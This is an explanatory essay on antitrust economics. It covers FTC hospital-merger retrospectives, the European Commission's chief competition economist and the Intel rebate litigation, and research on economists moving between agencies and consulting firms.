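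David Argue of the consulting firm EI objected that the studies left out changes in quality. The criticism was fair, because a higher price might pay for better care. Patrick Romano and David Balan later examined clinical quality at Highland Park and found little evidence that the merger had improved it.

### The Evanston decision

The FTC began investigating both Illinois mergers in 2002. In 2004 it closed the Waukegan investigation, having found no evidence of harm, and brought a case against Evanston. Because the merger was four years old, the FTC could use actual prices instead of predicting them. Haas-Wilson was its expert witness. Evanston argued that it had been charging too little and had discovered this only when it learned what Highland Park charged. Elzinga testified that his own test was unsuitable for hospitals.

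An administrative law judge found the merger illegal and ordered Evanston to sell Highland Park. In 2007 the commissioners agreed that the merger was illegal but let Evanston keep the hospital, provided that Evanston and Highland Park negotiated separately with insurers. Two negotiating teams with the same owner have little reason to compete, and eight health economists, led by David Dranove, questioned whether this would work.

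### Bargaining models and the rulings of 2016

The FTC also needed a better way to predict whether a merger would raise prices, because it could not wait for prices to rise before every challenge. In the early 2000s, several economists published models in which hospitals bargain with insurers. An insurer sells access to a network of hospitals, and a hospital can demand more if the network would be much less attractive without it. Suppose that dropping either of two neighbouring hospitals would cost an insurer $1 million in lost business, because most patients would accept the other one, but dropping both would cost $5 million. A merger would let the hospitals demand more, because their single owner could threaten the insurer with a $5 million loss, while each hospital could threaten only a $1 million loss on its own.

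Economists usually measure how closely two hospitals compete by estimating what share of one hospital's lost patients would go to the other if an insurer dropped the first from its network, according to *A Review of the Economic Literature on Cross-Market Health Care Mergers*.

Garmon later tested such tools on 28 completed hospital mergers by comparing their predictions with actual price changes. He found that the tools made mistakes but identified harmful mergers more accurately than measures of concentration did.

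The FTC started winning hospital merger cases again in the late 2000s. In *From Rockford to Joplin and Back Again* (2014), Capps credits the new economic models, one of which he helped develop. The FTC obtained 13 federal injunctions in hospital cases from 2008 to 2018, compared with two from 1997 to 2007, partly because it rarely sued in the earlier period.

Some judges still relied on counts of patients who travelled for care. In May 2016 a federal judge in Pennsylvania refused to block a merger between Penn State Hershey Medical Center and PinnacleHealth, partly because about 43 percent of Hershey's patients came from outside the FTC's proposed market. The next month a judge in Chicago ruled against the FTC over a merger between Advocate and NorthShore, the renamed owner of Evanston.

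Appeals courts reversed both decisions that autumn, 14 years after Muris's task force began. In the Pennsylvania case, the court held that patient flows alone cannot define a hospital market, and that the judge should have considered how insurers would respond to a price increase. In the Chicago case, the court warned against the "silent majority fallacy", the assumption that patients who stay would behave like those who travel. The hospitals abandoned both mergers.

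### What the research needed

The economists had time for the work partly because a wave of mergers had ended in early 2001. The bureau had lacked a dedicated research unit since about 1986, but by the late 1990s it let some economists spend 10 to 30 percent of their time on research, according to Pautler. They could also publish their work, and the hospital studies came out as FTC working papers and then, in 2011, in a journal issue that also carried critiques of them.

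The data would have been the hardest thing for an outsider to get, because no university could have forced insurers to reveal what they paid each hospital. Accounts differ on which power the FTC used to get it. Froeb and colleagues write that the agency used its general power to order companies to file reports. Pautler says it used other compulsory powers, because the studies might lead to lawsuits.

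Muris deserves credit for asking a question that might have had an embarrassing answer. But the project was less threatening than most self-examination, because evidence of higher prices would mainly show that judges had been wrong to rule against the government. It could also show that the FTC had been wrong not to challenge some mergers, such as Evanston's.

Pautler writes that earlier FTC managers avoided studying the results of the agency's own actions for years, which he attributes to fear of being "proven imperfect". The agency once held back research for several months so that the findings could not influence a case before the Supreme Court. From 1995 to 1997, its lawyers and economists argued over what a study of merger settlements should cover. The economists wanted to know whether the settlements had protected competition, while the lawyers wanted to review only how the FTC had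 carried them out. The lawyers won, and three economists who had been working on the broader question since 1991 largely gave up.

There were exceptions. In a 1988 newspaper article, Chairman Daniel Oliver challenged readers to name a merger the government had allowed that had hurt consumers. FTC economists responded with a 1992 study of three mergers, which found a large price increase after one, in the titanium dioxide industry. In 1990 Oliver's successor, Janet Steiger, described reviews of four mergers that the agency had come close to challenging, in oil refining, hospitals, pedal harps and engine bearings. None found that prices had risen, but the reviews relied on interviews, and Farrell and colleagues think such reviews are often unconvincing.

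### From single mergers to merger policy

Retrospectives can also test an agency's general rules. Daniel Hosken, Luke Olson and Loren Smith studied 14 supermarket mergers from 2007 and 2008. Prices rose after four of the eight mergers in highly concentrated markets and fell after one. In moderately concentrated markets, prices rose after one of the six mergers and fell after four. Concentration was therefore a useful but unreliable warning sign of price increases.

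Such studies are less useful for judging whether enforcement as a whole is too weak. Researchers tend to pick mergers that agencies nearly challenged, and these probably raise prices more often than mergers in general. The economist Dennis Carlton adds that even a well-designed policy will let through some mergers that raise prices, so researchers also need to know what the agency predicted.

Blocked mergers are even harder to study. In 2000, the FTC voted three to two to stop the baby food makers Heinz and Beech-Nut from merging, although its lawyers and economists had both recommended against a challenge. Eight years later, an FTC economist, Viola Chen, found that real prices had not changed and that the market leader, Gerber, had increased its share of traditional jarred baby food sales from 72 to 80 percent. Nobody can tell from this whether the merger would have made things better or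 worse.

### Do agency economists make good inventors?

Froeb and colleagues treat the hospital studies as a leading example of innovation by agency economists. They say that universities train economists to value new methods, and that casework then gives them messy problems and opponents who look for every weakness in their work.

In one account, a professor came to the Justice Department in the 1980s on behalf of two merging brands. He used supermarket data to show that each brand would lose many customers if it raised its price. He had not noticed that his figures also showed many of those customers switching to the other brand. The government's economists used his estimates to simulate the merger, and the government successfully challenged it.

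All three authors once held senior posts at the agencies, and Froeb ran the FTC's economics bureau from 2003 to 2005, while the hospital project was under way. They make the project's results sound more consistent than they were, because they write that the studies found double-digit price increases but don't mention Waukegan, where prices fell for most of the insurers.

Successful methods are also easier to find than abandoned ones, and a list of successes can't show how often agency economists get things wrong. For example, the article praises critical loss analysis, which two former FTC officials, Barry Harris and Joseph Simons, introduced in 1989, but it also names the traditional version of that technique among the tools that had made hospital markets look too large. People with agency experience had therefore helped to create the problem that the hospital studies addressed. Simons later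 chaired the FTC and promoted retrospectives as "critical self-examination", in the words of an FTC press release.

The Justice Department also failed in 2008, when it cleared a joint venture between the brewers Miller and Coors. Its model predicted that cost savings would cancel out most of the pressure to raise prices. Nathan Miller and Matthew Weinberg later found that the two companies' prices had risen well above the prediction, and that the price of Budweiser, a competitor's beer, had also risen significantly.

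Academic research also contributed a good deal to the bargaining models. The hospital work shows that agency economists are well placed to test methods and introduce them in court, because they can get confidential data and their agency loses cases when its methods fail. There is much weaker evidence that they are better than academics at inventing methods.

### Retrospectives in 2025 and 2026

Under Simons, the FTC announced plans to expand its retrospective programme. It promised more staff time, an annual public summary of the lessons, and studies that could fill gaps in the existing research, which contains little on innovation or wages. In December 2025 the FTC's website still listed the extra staff time and the annual summary among its plans.

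The published work shows little sign of an expansion. In March 2026 the FTC's list of its economists' retrospectives contained 33 studies, and only one was more recent than 2021, a 2023 article by Keith Brand, Garmon and Ted Rosenbaum on hospital mergers from 2009 to 2016. Journals are slow and websites go out of date, so the list doesn't prove that the work has stopped. But economists' research hours had already fallen between 2010 and 2014, according to an inspector general's report that Froeb and colleagues cite, and in July 2021 the FTC paused most public appearances by its staff.

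One project concerns hospital mergers that states have exempted from antitrust law on the condition that the state supervises the merged hospitals. In 2019 the FTC ordered five insurers and two hospital systems to provide data on prices, quality, access to care and wages. One of the two systems is Ballad Health, formed in 2018 when the two largest hospital groups on the Tennessee-Virginia border merged. In early 2026 FTC staff warned Tennessee's legislators that patients could be at risk if the state's approval of the merger expired. Ballad would presumably still dominate hospital care in the region, but the state would no longer supervise it.

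## The European Commission's chief competition economist

The American agencies lost hospital merger cases for about ten years before the FTC asked its economists to find out why. The European Commission reacted faster. It lost three merger cases between June and October 2002 and appointed its first chief competition economist, Lars-Hendrik Röller, in July 2003.

### Three defeats in 2002

In 2002, challenges to the Commission's merger bans went first to the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, and then to the Court of Justice. Mario Monti, the competition commissioner from 1999 to 2004, issued eight bans in about his first two years. The courts overturned four of them, as the Brussels competition lawyer Levy recounts in *Mario Monti’s Legacy in EC Merger Control* (2005). They overturned one mainly on a technicality, because the firms had dropped the deal the day before the ban.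 The other three were the Commission's defeats of 2002.

Schneider and Legrand were French makers of electrical equipment. The judges called some of the Commission's findings about their merger "abstract" and its evidence "lacking". They also held that the Commission had not given Schneider a fair chance to answer one of its main objections.

Tetra Laval dominated the market for cartons that keep drinks fresh without refrigeration, and it wanted to buy Sidel, a leading maker of machines for plastic bottles. The Commission feared that Tetra would use its dominance in cartons to make customers buy Sidel's machines too. The court agreed that this was possible. But Tetra could do it only to customers who bought both kinds of packaging, and there were not yet enough of them. The Commission's case therefore depended on rapid growth in the use of plastic bottles, which it had predicted but not proved.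 The Commission appealed and lost in 2005.

### What was missing in Airtours

The third case concerned two British tour operators, Airtours and First Choice. Together they would have had 32 percent of the British market for package holidays to nearby countries. Thomson and Thomas Cook, the two other big operators, would have brought the combined share to more than 80 percent. The Commission thought that each of the three remaining companies would offer fewer holidays, knowing that the other two would do the same, and that prices would then rise without any meeting to fix them. Competition lawyers call this collective dominance, and economists call it tacit collusion.

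Such an understanding is fragile. Suppose that each operator sells 100 holidays at a profit of £50 when all three hold back, and so earns £5,000. If one of them adds 40 holidays and the price drops slightly, it might earn £45 on each of 140, or £6,300. It will hold back only if it expects the others to notice and retaliate, and expects to lose more than £1,300 as a result. Airtours and the Commission therefore agreed that the Commission had to prove that the operators could monitor each other, that they could punish any operator that broke the understanding, and that smaller rivals and customers could not undermine it.

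In *Airtours plc v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), the Court of First Instance found that the Commission had proved none of the three conditions. Rivals could not easily see what an operator was doing, because its total capacity was the sum of many decisions about individual holidays. They could not punish it quickly either, because they could not add enough holidays of similar quality in time. The Commission had also asked whether any single small operator could compete effectively with the big three, when it should have asked whether all the small operators together could add enough holidays to make the plan unprofitable. Evans and Grave (2005) set out these findings in *The Changing Role of Economics in Competition Policy Decisions*.

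The Commission had also misread the evidence it did have. It took the operators' cautious capacity planning as a sign of a tendency towards collective dominance. But because demand for holidays is volatile, caution makes sense for competitive firms too. In 1995 the operators had all overestimated demand and had to sell off holidays at heavy discounts, which the judges considered an ordinary risk of the trade.

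British officials had spent a year studying the same industry and concluded in 1997 that competition was strong. The Commission replied that the big operators had since bought up many smaller ones. The judges checked the figures and found that the three leading firms' share of all foreign package holidays had fallen from 51 percent in 1996 to 47 percent in 1998. The main change was that Thomas Cook had grown from 6 to 20 percent of the market for nearby destinations, which gave the leaders a large new competitor. The Commission also had figures on recent growth in demand but had left them out.

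The court accepted some of the Commission's analysis, for example that distant destinations were a separate market, since an average week there cost £781 in the summer of 1998, compared with £369 at a nearer destination. But it found "errors, omissions and inconsistencies of utmost gravity" in the rest.

The British economist John Kay complained that the court considered only whether the Commission had reached its answer in the right way, not whether the answer was right. He was correct, and this is a limit of judicial review. In 2007 the Commission cleared two deals that reduced the four big operators to two. This doesn't show that the 1999 ban was a mistake, because by 2007 customers could easily book flights and hotels online.

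Losing in court did not necessarily cost the Commission money. Airtours, by then called MyTravel, sued for damages, and the Court of First Instance held that annulling a merger ban is not enough by itself to make the EU liable.

### Did the defeats create the post?

Evans and Grave report that many people at the time saw the appointment as a response to the court's criticism. In *The Origins of the Chief Economist Team* (2018), Philip Lowe says that it would be wrong to link the post only to the defeats in court. Lowe ran DG Competition, the Commission's competition department, from 2002 to 2010 and helped to design the post. In the 1990s, officials increasingly recognised that judging a deal or a contract by its legal form could lead to too much enforcement as well as too little. American officials also criticised the Commission's decisions against American companies, and could point out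 that both of their own agencies had an economics office while DG Competition had none.

The record supports Lowe on the general trend. In 1992 the Commission was already using something close to the price-increase test in Baxter's 1982 guidelines to define a market for bottled water, and it officially adopted that test in 1997. When Röller took the job, Monti said he wanted to "strengthen further" the economics behind the Commission's decisions, according to Agence Europe's *Mr Röller appointed Chief Economist* (2003).

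The more economic approach was older than the court defeats, but without them the Commission would probably have created the post of chief competition economist later or given it less weight. Lowe recalls that people were already debating the post when he arrived in September 2002, but that was after the Airtours judgment in June. The Commission's reform paper of late 2001 mainly covered which mergers it should review, how it should share cases with national agencies, the legal test and procedure. Levy calls its proposals relatively modest. Lowe says he wanted the appointment to show the court that the Commission had listened.

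It isn't obvious that a chief economist was the right remedy. Evans and Grave argue that the Commission had plenty of economics in 2001 but used it badly. Well-qualified economists worked on all sides of the General Electric and Honeywell merger, which the Commission banned that year, drawing strong American criticism. The Commission's merger officials had plenty of theories about how a deal might cause harm, but they did not check whether the conditions for each theory held. Evans was advising Microsoft against the Commission when he wrote this, but the Airtours judgment supports his argument. DG Competition needed someone with the standing to say that a theory had not passed its tests.

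### The design of 2003

The Commission limited the chief economist's term to three years. Lowe explains that this was meant to protect the holder's independence and academic integrity. A professor who will soon return to a university has less reason to please the department's managers, and brings knowledge of recent research. But the limit also means that the department keeps losing its most senior economist, often soon after he has learned how cases work.

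Lowe says the Commission kept to the limit even though at least one commissioner wanted to forget it. The dates don't quite support this. A 2006 announcement, *Nieuwe chef-econoom DG Mededinging*, described the term of Röller's successor, Damien Neven, as non-renewable, but Neven stayed until January 2011. The Commission now openly allows an extension of up to two years. This reduces turnover but gives the chief economist a reason to stay on good terms with the people who decide on the extension.

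The chief economist can lend economists to the team investigating a case, and that team's manager decides what they work on. Embedding them has the usual advantage that they join early and work on questions that matter to the case. But a manager who wants to avoid an awkward question can assign them other work. Markham tried a similar arrangement at the FTC in the 1950s, when economists worked alongside lawyers but still reported to him.

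The Commission gave the chief economist the right to an independent view of how an investigation is going and how it should end, to offset the case manager's control. He reports directly to the head of DG Competition. His recommendations on important cases go to the competition commissioner and, where necessary, to all the commissioners, who take the final decision together, so they can learn when the economists and the case team disagree. DG Competition's managers worried about this independence from the start. Lowe admits that it could cause friction, though he thinks Röller and Neven handled it well. The chief economist's team also helps to defend the Commission's decisions in court, so its members may have to support a decision that their chief advised against. FTC economists have a similar dual role.

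The chief economist's opinions are kept secret. Lowe says that officials seriously discussed releasing them, then chose to treat them like the advice of the Commission's lawyers. An economist can write more frankly if the merging companies will never read the opinion, and companies can't quote it in court against the Commission. A 2010 article on Mondaq called the chief economist "an integral check and balance", but outsiders have to take this largely on trust. Coate could count how often the FTC followed its economists because he worked there and had the files, but nobody outside the Commission can do the same for its chief economist.

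### The team and its present head

Röller started with about ten economists. By 2024 the team had about 29 economists and two assistants, and half of the staff had permanent jobs, according to the vacancy notice for his latest successor, the European Commission's *Objava slobodnog radnog mjesta glavnog ekonomista za tržišno natjecanje* (2024). A June 2026 recruitment notice, the European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2026), gave the number as around 25 economists and analysts in two units. That is about half the number of economists with doctorates at the US Antitrust Division, though the European team has a wider remit that includes government subsidies to companies, foreign subsidies and the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that regulates the largest online platforms.

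Unfilled jobs may explain some of the fall. The European Commission's *Call for Expressions of Interest for the Selection of Temporary Staff* (2025) sought about six economists, at starting salaries of roughly €6,000 or €7,600 a month before allowances and tax. Their contracts last up to four years and can be extended for two more. Short contracts bring in people with recent training, but a large case can last longer than a contract, and many economists who leave join consulting firms.

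Emanuele Tarantino, a professor at Luiss University in Rome, has been chief economist since late 2024. LexBlog (2024) reports that the Commission appointed him on 2 October 2024 for three years, with a possible extension of up to two. An official had filled in since August 2023, after the Commission's first choice, the American economist Fiona Scott Morton, withdrew in a dispute over her consulting work and nationality. The vacancy notice required a doctorate, 15 years of professional experience and EU citizenship. It also said the chief economist would not take part in making policy but might occasionally contribute to particular policy instruments.

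The department's September 2026 organisation chart (European Commission, 2026) still shows Tarantino in charge of two units. It also lists a separate adviser on evaluating past decisions and a chief technology officer with a data unit, so economists are no longer the only specialists with their own office.

### Decisions after 2003

The Commission banned no mergers between the start of 2002 and October 2004, after eight bans in the previous three years. According to Levy, the courts mostly upheld the Commission's decisions after the defeats of 2002. The bans stopped more than a year and a half before Röller started work as chief economist, so his work can't explain why they stopped. The Commission had become cautious after losing. Bans were also always rare, with only 18 in about 2,550 notified deals since 1990, so a few more or fewer could change the apparent trend.

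Economists helped to extend the Commission's powers as well as to restrain their use. Until May 2004, the Commission could ban a merger only if it created or strengthened a dominant position. If the second and third largest firms in a market merged, they might raise prices because each had been the other's closest competitor. But it would be hard to call the merged firm dominant if it was still smaller than the leader. The Commission can now ban any merger that would "significantly impede" effective competition, which covers this case. Its guidelines for mergers between competitors, also published in 2004, use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

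Roeller and Stehmann (2006), in *The Year 2005 at DG Competition*, argued that the growing attention to effects had already changed how the Commission assessed cases. Röller was describing his own office's work, but later research is consistent with that claim. In *25 Years of European Merger Control* (2021), Affeldt, Duso and Szücs analysed the Commission's merger decisions from 1990 to 2014. They found that market shares and concentration mattered less after the 2004 reform, while barriers to entry and the risk of shutting out rivals mattered more. The study doesn't show whether the decisions improved, and it can't separate the chief economist's influence from that of the new law and guidelines, which came within a year of his arrival.

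The Commission still lost court cases after it hired economists, sometimes because of how it used their work. In 2013 it stopped the parcel company UPS from buying its rival TNT, relying partly on a statistical model of prices. The General Court annulled the ban in 2017 because the Commission had changed the model late in the case and never shown UPS the final version. By then FedEx had bought TNT.

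The courts also demanded good evidence for approvals. In 2006 they annulled the Commission's clearance of a merger between the music businesses of Sony and Bertelsmann, although the Court of Justice set that ruling aside two years later.

### Intel

Evans and Grave predicted in 2005 that the Commission might not apply careful economics to abuse of dominance unless the courts forced it to. They had some reason to think so, because in 2003 the court that had been so strict about mergers upheld Commission decisions against discounts by the tyre maker Michelin and by British Airways without requiring much evidence of harm. The Intel case changed this, but it took 15 years.

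In May 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, then its largest fine on a single company. Intel had given rebates to Dell, HP, NEC and Lenovo on condition that they bought all or nearly all of their main processors from it, and had paid a German electronics retailer to sell only computers with Intel chips. The Commission considered such rebates illegal by their nature when a dominant firm offers them. But it also ran an economic test to see whether a competitor with the same costs as Intel could have matched the rebates without losing money.

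Suppose a computer maker needs 100 chips at $100 each, and Intel takes 10 percent off the whole order if the maker buys only from Intel. The bill is then $9,000. A competitor can realistically hope to supply only 20 of the chips, because the maker's customers insist on Intel in the other machines. If the maker buys 80 chips from Intel without the rebate, it pays $8,000. The competitor therefore has to supply its 20 chips for less than $1,000, or $50 each. If a chip costs $60 to make, even an equally efficient competitor can't do this. In general, with a list price *p*, a rebate *r* and a share *s* of the order open to competition, the competitor has to beat a price of

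*p* × (1 − *r*/*s*)

The result depends heavily on *s*. If the competitor could supply 40 of the 100 chips, it would have to beat a price of only $75 and could make a profit. The rebate is the same in both cases, so an error in estimating *s* can make a lawful discount look unlawful.

The General Court upheld the fine in 2014. It agreed that such rebates were illegal by their nature, so it saw no need to check the Commission's calculations. In 2017 the Court of Justice disagreed, ruling that if a dominant company produces evidence that its rebates could not shut out an equally efficient competitor, the Commission must examine whether they could, considering factors such as their size, duration and market coverage. It also held that the General Court should have considered Intel's criticisms of the test, because the test had played an important part in the Commission's decision.

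Kirat and Marty (2019), in *The Late Emerging Consensus Among American Economists on Antitrust Laws*, took the 2017 judgment as an apparent endorsement of the more economic approach. The General Court then reviewed the calculations for each company and found errors in all of them. For HP, for instance, the Commission had not shown that the rebates could exclude a competitor throughout the period in which it had found an infringement. The General Court annulled the whole fine in January 2022, and the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's appeal in October 2024.

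The Commission kept the part of its case that did not depend on a price test. Intel had also paid computer makers to delay or restrict products with chips from its rival AMD, and the Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for these payments in 2023. The General Court reduced the fine to about €237 million in December 2025.

The chief economist's office had existed for nearly six years when the Commission fined Intel. Because the office's opinions are secret, the public can't tell whether it failed by approving the calculations, or whether it warned that the data were too thin and the case team went ahead anyway.

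### Slower cases, harder proof and the German tradition

Critics of the more economic approach can point to Intel as evidence that it makes cases too slow. Lowe accepts that there is a trade-off between speed and evidence. He remembers a director telling the commissioner that the team had a solid theory and could ask the companies for the missing facts later, and a chief economist asking for six more months to study bidding data. Legal deadlines limit how long economists can take in merger reviews, but investigations of dominant firms have no such deadlines. But a quick decision saves little time if a court annuls it, and much of the delay over Intel came from the General Court's refusal to examine the test the first time.

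Detailed economics also raises the burden on the agency. Courts require more evidence for more complex theories of harm, and large companies can pay experts to find fault with all of it. In its Tetra Laval appeal, the Commission complained that the court had set a disproportionate standard of proof that favoured merging companies over consumers. The worry was justified, because a stricter standard will let through more harmful mergers along with the harmless ones. But in 2023, in a case about British mobile phone networks, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission only has to show that harm is more likely than not.

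German competition lawyers objected more fundamentally that, in their tradition, the law protects the competitive process and the freedom to compete, whether or not anyone can measure a loss to consumers. On this view, a dominant firm that ties up its customers does wrong by closing the market to others, even if prices stay low for now. This approach gives companies clearer rules and spares the authorities from predicting what would have happened otherwise. Lowe's main reply is that rules based on the form of a practice were often wrong, both banning harmless conduct and allowing harmful conduct. That is convincing for practices that sometimes help customers, such as many discounts, but less so where the damage takes years to appear, because the economic tests mostly measure effects on current prices and competitors.

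Kirat and Marty show that in the late 1930s American economists with very different views, including Henry Simons of Chicago, supported antitrust law as a way to prevent concentrations of economic power. This disagreement is therefore not simply between lawyers and economists.

The EU has since moved partly back towards fixed rules. The Digital Markets Act bans the largest platforms from certain practices, such as ranking their own services above competitors', without requiring the Commission to prove harm in each case. In August 2024 the Commission published draft guidelines under which it would presume that some practices by dominant firms, including rebates for customers who buy only from them, are harmful unless the firm produces evidence to the contrary.

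## Economists who move between agencies and consulting firms

Many economists who leave the Commission's team join consulting firms, and merging companies pay those firms to argue against the Commission. Economists also move from consulting firms to the Commission. Critics call this movement the revolving door and fear that it leads to capture, where an agency's decisions come to favour the companies it oversees.

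### The market for competition economists

A company that wants approval for a difficult merger usually hires an economic consultancy as well as a law firm. The consultancy's economists analyse the company's data, write reports for the agency and testify if the case goes to court. Compass Lexecon, Charles River Associates and RBB Economics lead the European market. Tommaso Valletti, the Commission's chief competition economist from 2016 to 2019, writes that the leading consultancies employ more than 1,000 economists and that the top three take in well over $1 billion a year.

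Consulting firms want people who know how agencies work. *Spamming the regulator*, by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, counted 14 former competition officials among 52 people at four consultancies in Brussels. Philip Lowe, the former head of DG Competition, became a partner at one of them, Oxera. Economists also move the other way, and 13 of the 29 on DG Competition's chief economist team had worked as consultants. One economist joined the team in 2007, left for Charles River in 2011, moved to Compass Lexecon, returned to the Commission in 2016 and went back to Compass Lexecon in 2020. Corporate Europe Observatory objects that the rules allow such moves, but doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the rules.

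The best-paid consultants earn far more than any agency could offer. *The Revolving Door In Federal Antitrust Enforcement* (Beaty, 2022) cites a ProPublica investigation of Dennis Carlton, a Chicago professor who once led the Antitrust Division's economists. He charged clients at least $1,350 an hour. At that rate, just over three weeks of full-time work comes to $172,400, a senior US government official's annual salary in 2021.

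Some consultancies work for both sides of the same case. In a case about e-book prices, one Compass Lexecon economist testified for the government that Apple had inflated prices by 19 percent. Another testified for Apple that the figure was 1.9 percent, according to the Revolving Door Project, the campaign group that published Beaty's report.

### How the market could bend decisions

The most familiar worry is that economists go easy on companies in the hope of a job. De Chiara and Schwarz (2021), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why this can happen without any explicit deal. A firm can hire a former official openly, citing the person's skill, and everyone still at the agency can see that the firm rewards leniency. A bribe has to be hidden, so other officials would never learn of the reward.

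Job offers can buy leniency only if the firm deals with the agency often enough to need a reputation for rewarding it, and most merging companies don't. Broulík (2018), in *Social Capture of EU Competition Policy*, reports a common view that job offers seldom capture competition agencies, because these agencies oversee the whole economy instead of one industry. But the same few consultancies work on many of the cases, so they could build such a reputation. They have less reason than their clients to want leniency, though, because they earn their fees from contested cases and would have little work if an agency approved everything.

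Broulík is more concerned about friendship and status. Officials may identify with the lawyers and economists in private practice, look up to them and befriend them. These practitioners work mainly for large companies and tend to oppose intervention, and officials may absorb their outlook even without thinking about a future job. Broulík concludes only that this kind of capture is plausible. Old loyalties can have a similar effect, and Beaty points out that agency economists may face a former boss on the opposing side whose recommendation they still need.

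Companies can also overload an agency with studies they pay for. The Commission must consider everything that merging companies submit, and a court may annul its decision if it doesn't. A company can hire another consultancy within days, while the Commission must run a full tender for all but small outside contracts. An overloaded team may let a weak argument pass because it has no time to refute it.

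The methods themselves can favour whoever has the most money. If an agency is persuaded only by statistical studies, a small competitor that can't afford one will struggle to make its case. Technical methods also let consultants make convenient choices. One common measure of how much a merger might raise prices is the gross upward pricing pressure index (GUPPI). For two products with the same price, it multiplies the share of one product's lost customers who would switch to the other by the profit margin on that other product. If 20 percent would switch and the margin is 50 percent, the index is 10 percent. A consultant who convinces the agency that the true margin is 25 percent halves the index. Valletti accuses consultants of "torturing data" to get such results.

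The same job market might instead make agency economists stricter. Consultancies want people who can find flaws in an argument, and agency economists can show this skill when they review what merging companies submit. *Against Being Against the Revolving Door*, a law review article, argues that officials may increase their later earning power by doing their jobs well.

### Where departing economists go

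Beaty's report traces people who left the American agencies between 2014 and 2021. The Revolving Door Project used freedom of information requests to get their names, then looked for their next jobs on LinkedIn and in professional biographies. It found that 24 of 50 economists went to consultancies or to corporations active in mergers.

The exact share is uncertain. Beaty's separate figures for the two agencies add up to only about 45 economists, which would raise the share to a little over half. But she left out everyone whose next job she couldn't find. Some of them had probably retired, and consultancies advertise their new hires, so the true share may well be lower. It also depends on who counts as an economist. An earlier count by the Revolving Door Project, which included more junior staff, found that only five of 32 people who left the FTC's economics bureau had joined consultancies,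 while more had gone into academia.

The pattern is clearer among leaders. Of the 20 people who had led the Antitrust Division's economists since 1983, 17 later worked for a consultancy or became affiliated with one. They include Luke Froeb, Joseph Farrell, Carl Shapiro and Barry Harris. Some former leaders also consult for the government. Aviv Nevo, who held the post in 2013 and 2014, listed eight cases he had worked on at his consultancy, three of them for the FTC or the Justice Department.

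These figures show where people went, but don't measure how they decided cases while in office. Steven Tenn left the FTC for Charles River Associates in 2015. At the FTC he had written the study that found large price increases after the Summit hospital merger, which suggests he was not trying to win favour with merging companies.

### Studies that link careers to decisions

To find out whether job prospects change officials' decisions, researchers have to observe those prospects while the officials are still in office. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) does this across the US government using a salary threshold. Officials whose basic salary reaches the threshold, $172,400 in 2021, may not contact their former agency on anyone else's behalf for a year after they leave. Officials who hope to profit from those contacts therefore have a reason to stay just below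 it.

In the simplest version of their model, the largest pay cut that an official would accept to avoid the ban, as a share of the threshold salary, is

λθτ / (*r* − μ)

Here λ is the yearly chance of a private job offer, θ is the value of the private job relative to the official's government earnings, and τ is the fraction of that value that the ban destroys. Dividing by *r* − μ, the discount rate minus the growth rate of pay, converts a yearly loss into a lifetime one. Suppose λ is 5 percent, θ is 1.5, τ is 3 percent, and *r* − μ is 5 percent. The official would give up as much as 4.5 percent of the threshold salary, or almost $7,800 in 2021.

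Kalmenovitz and colleagues searched about 20 million annual pay records from 166 agencies and found that salaries at 33 of them clustered just below the threshold. They estimate that 49 percent of officials at those 33 agencies responded to the threshold and gave up an average of $6,400 in pay.

They could test the effect on decisions at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, because the ban did not apply to its staff until 2014. After that, salaries began to cluster below the threshold, and SEC lawyers paid above it, whose prospects outside government had worsened, stepped up their enforcement. This is good evidence that the hope of a private job had made some regulators more lenient. But these were lawyers in charge of financial cases, and an FTC economist has less control over whether a case goes ahead.

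De Chiara and Schwarz describe a similar finding by Tabakovic and Wollmann that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms they later joined. The difference was smaller when the firms were less likely to hire. Those patents also received fewer citations, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards.

Other studies support the opposite prediction. De Chiara and Schwarz also cite research showing a weak link between aggressive enforcement by SEC lawyers and later jobs at law firms, although lawyers who joined firms in Washington tended to have been more lenient. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, studied the heads of 50 federal agencies. Agencies brought 53 percent more enforcement actions when their head had worked in the private sector. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between agencies, but presidents who want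 more enforcement may also choose different kinds of people to lead them. The study also measures past work in the private sector rather than the hope of a future job there.

Emery and Faccio found that companies were almost twice as likely to win government contracts after hiring a former official. Those contracts were also more than twice as likely to be renegotiated at a higher price. If the jobs had been rewards for past favours, they would have come after the contracts, so the companies were apparently hiring officials for their knowledge of how the government works. Taxpayers still paid for this through the higher prices.

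None of these studies examines decisions by antitrust economists, but together they suggest that job prospects affect some officials' decisions, and that the direction of the effect depends on what future employers value. A firm that wants a patent granted values leniency, while a consultancy may value an economist who can rebut a weak study, at least as long as its clients expect a contested case.

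### The volume and quality of paid studies

The evidence on paid studies comes mostly from Europe. *Spamming the regulator* (Jugl, Pagel and colleagues, 2023), the research paper from which the campaigners took their title, examined 108 mergers that the Commission investigated in depth between 2005 and 2020. The number of consultancies per case and the number of economic submissions both more than doubled over the period. DG Competition's staff had grown by 27 percent by 2009 and then stopped growing.

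Jugl and colleagues compared two energy mergers to look at quality. In 2008, StatoilHydro bought petrol stations from ConocoPhillips. It used one consultancy, which made five submissions, mostly before the legal deadlines began to run, and officials praised the cooperation. When General Electric bought Alstom's power business in 2015, it used two consultancies and several professors, who made 23 submissions. One submission contradicted another, and much of the Commission's decision, which was hundreds of pages long, explained why it rejected the consultants' and professors' claims.

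The rise in submissions doesn't prove that companies were trying to overwhelm the Commission. The merger rules of 2004 had just made economic evidence more important, so honest companies would have submitted more of it too. Jugl and colleagues expected companies to start submitting studies closer to the deadline, when they would do the most damage, but found no such shift. They did not test whether more submissions led to more approvals. Their counts come from the Commission's published decisions, so part of the increase could be due to decisions citing companies' submissions more fully. Padilla (2023), in *Expelling the Economists from EU Merger Control*, questioned the paper's evidence and the policies people were proposing based on it. One of the paper's co-authors works at DG Competition, and Padilla, a senior executive at Compass Lexecon, had at least as much at stake.

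Valletti tried to measure what consultants contribute to economics. He searched 20 years of the five leading general economics journals and the three leading journals on industrial organisation, the field that covers competition. The top three consultancies had produced 13 articles worldwide, almost all with an academic co-author. Economists at the FTC, the Antitrust Division and DG Competition had produced more than 70, although the three agencies together employ only about 160 economists.

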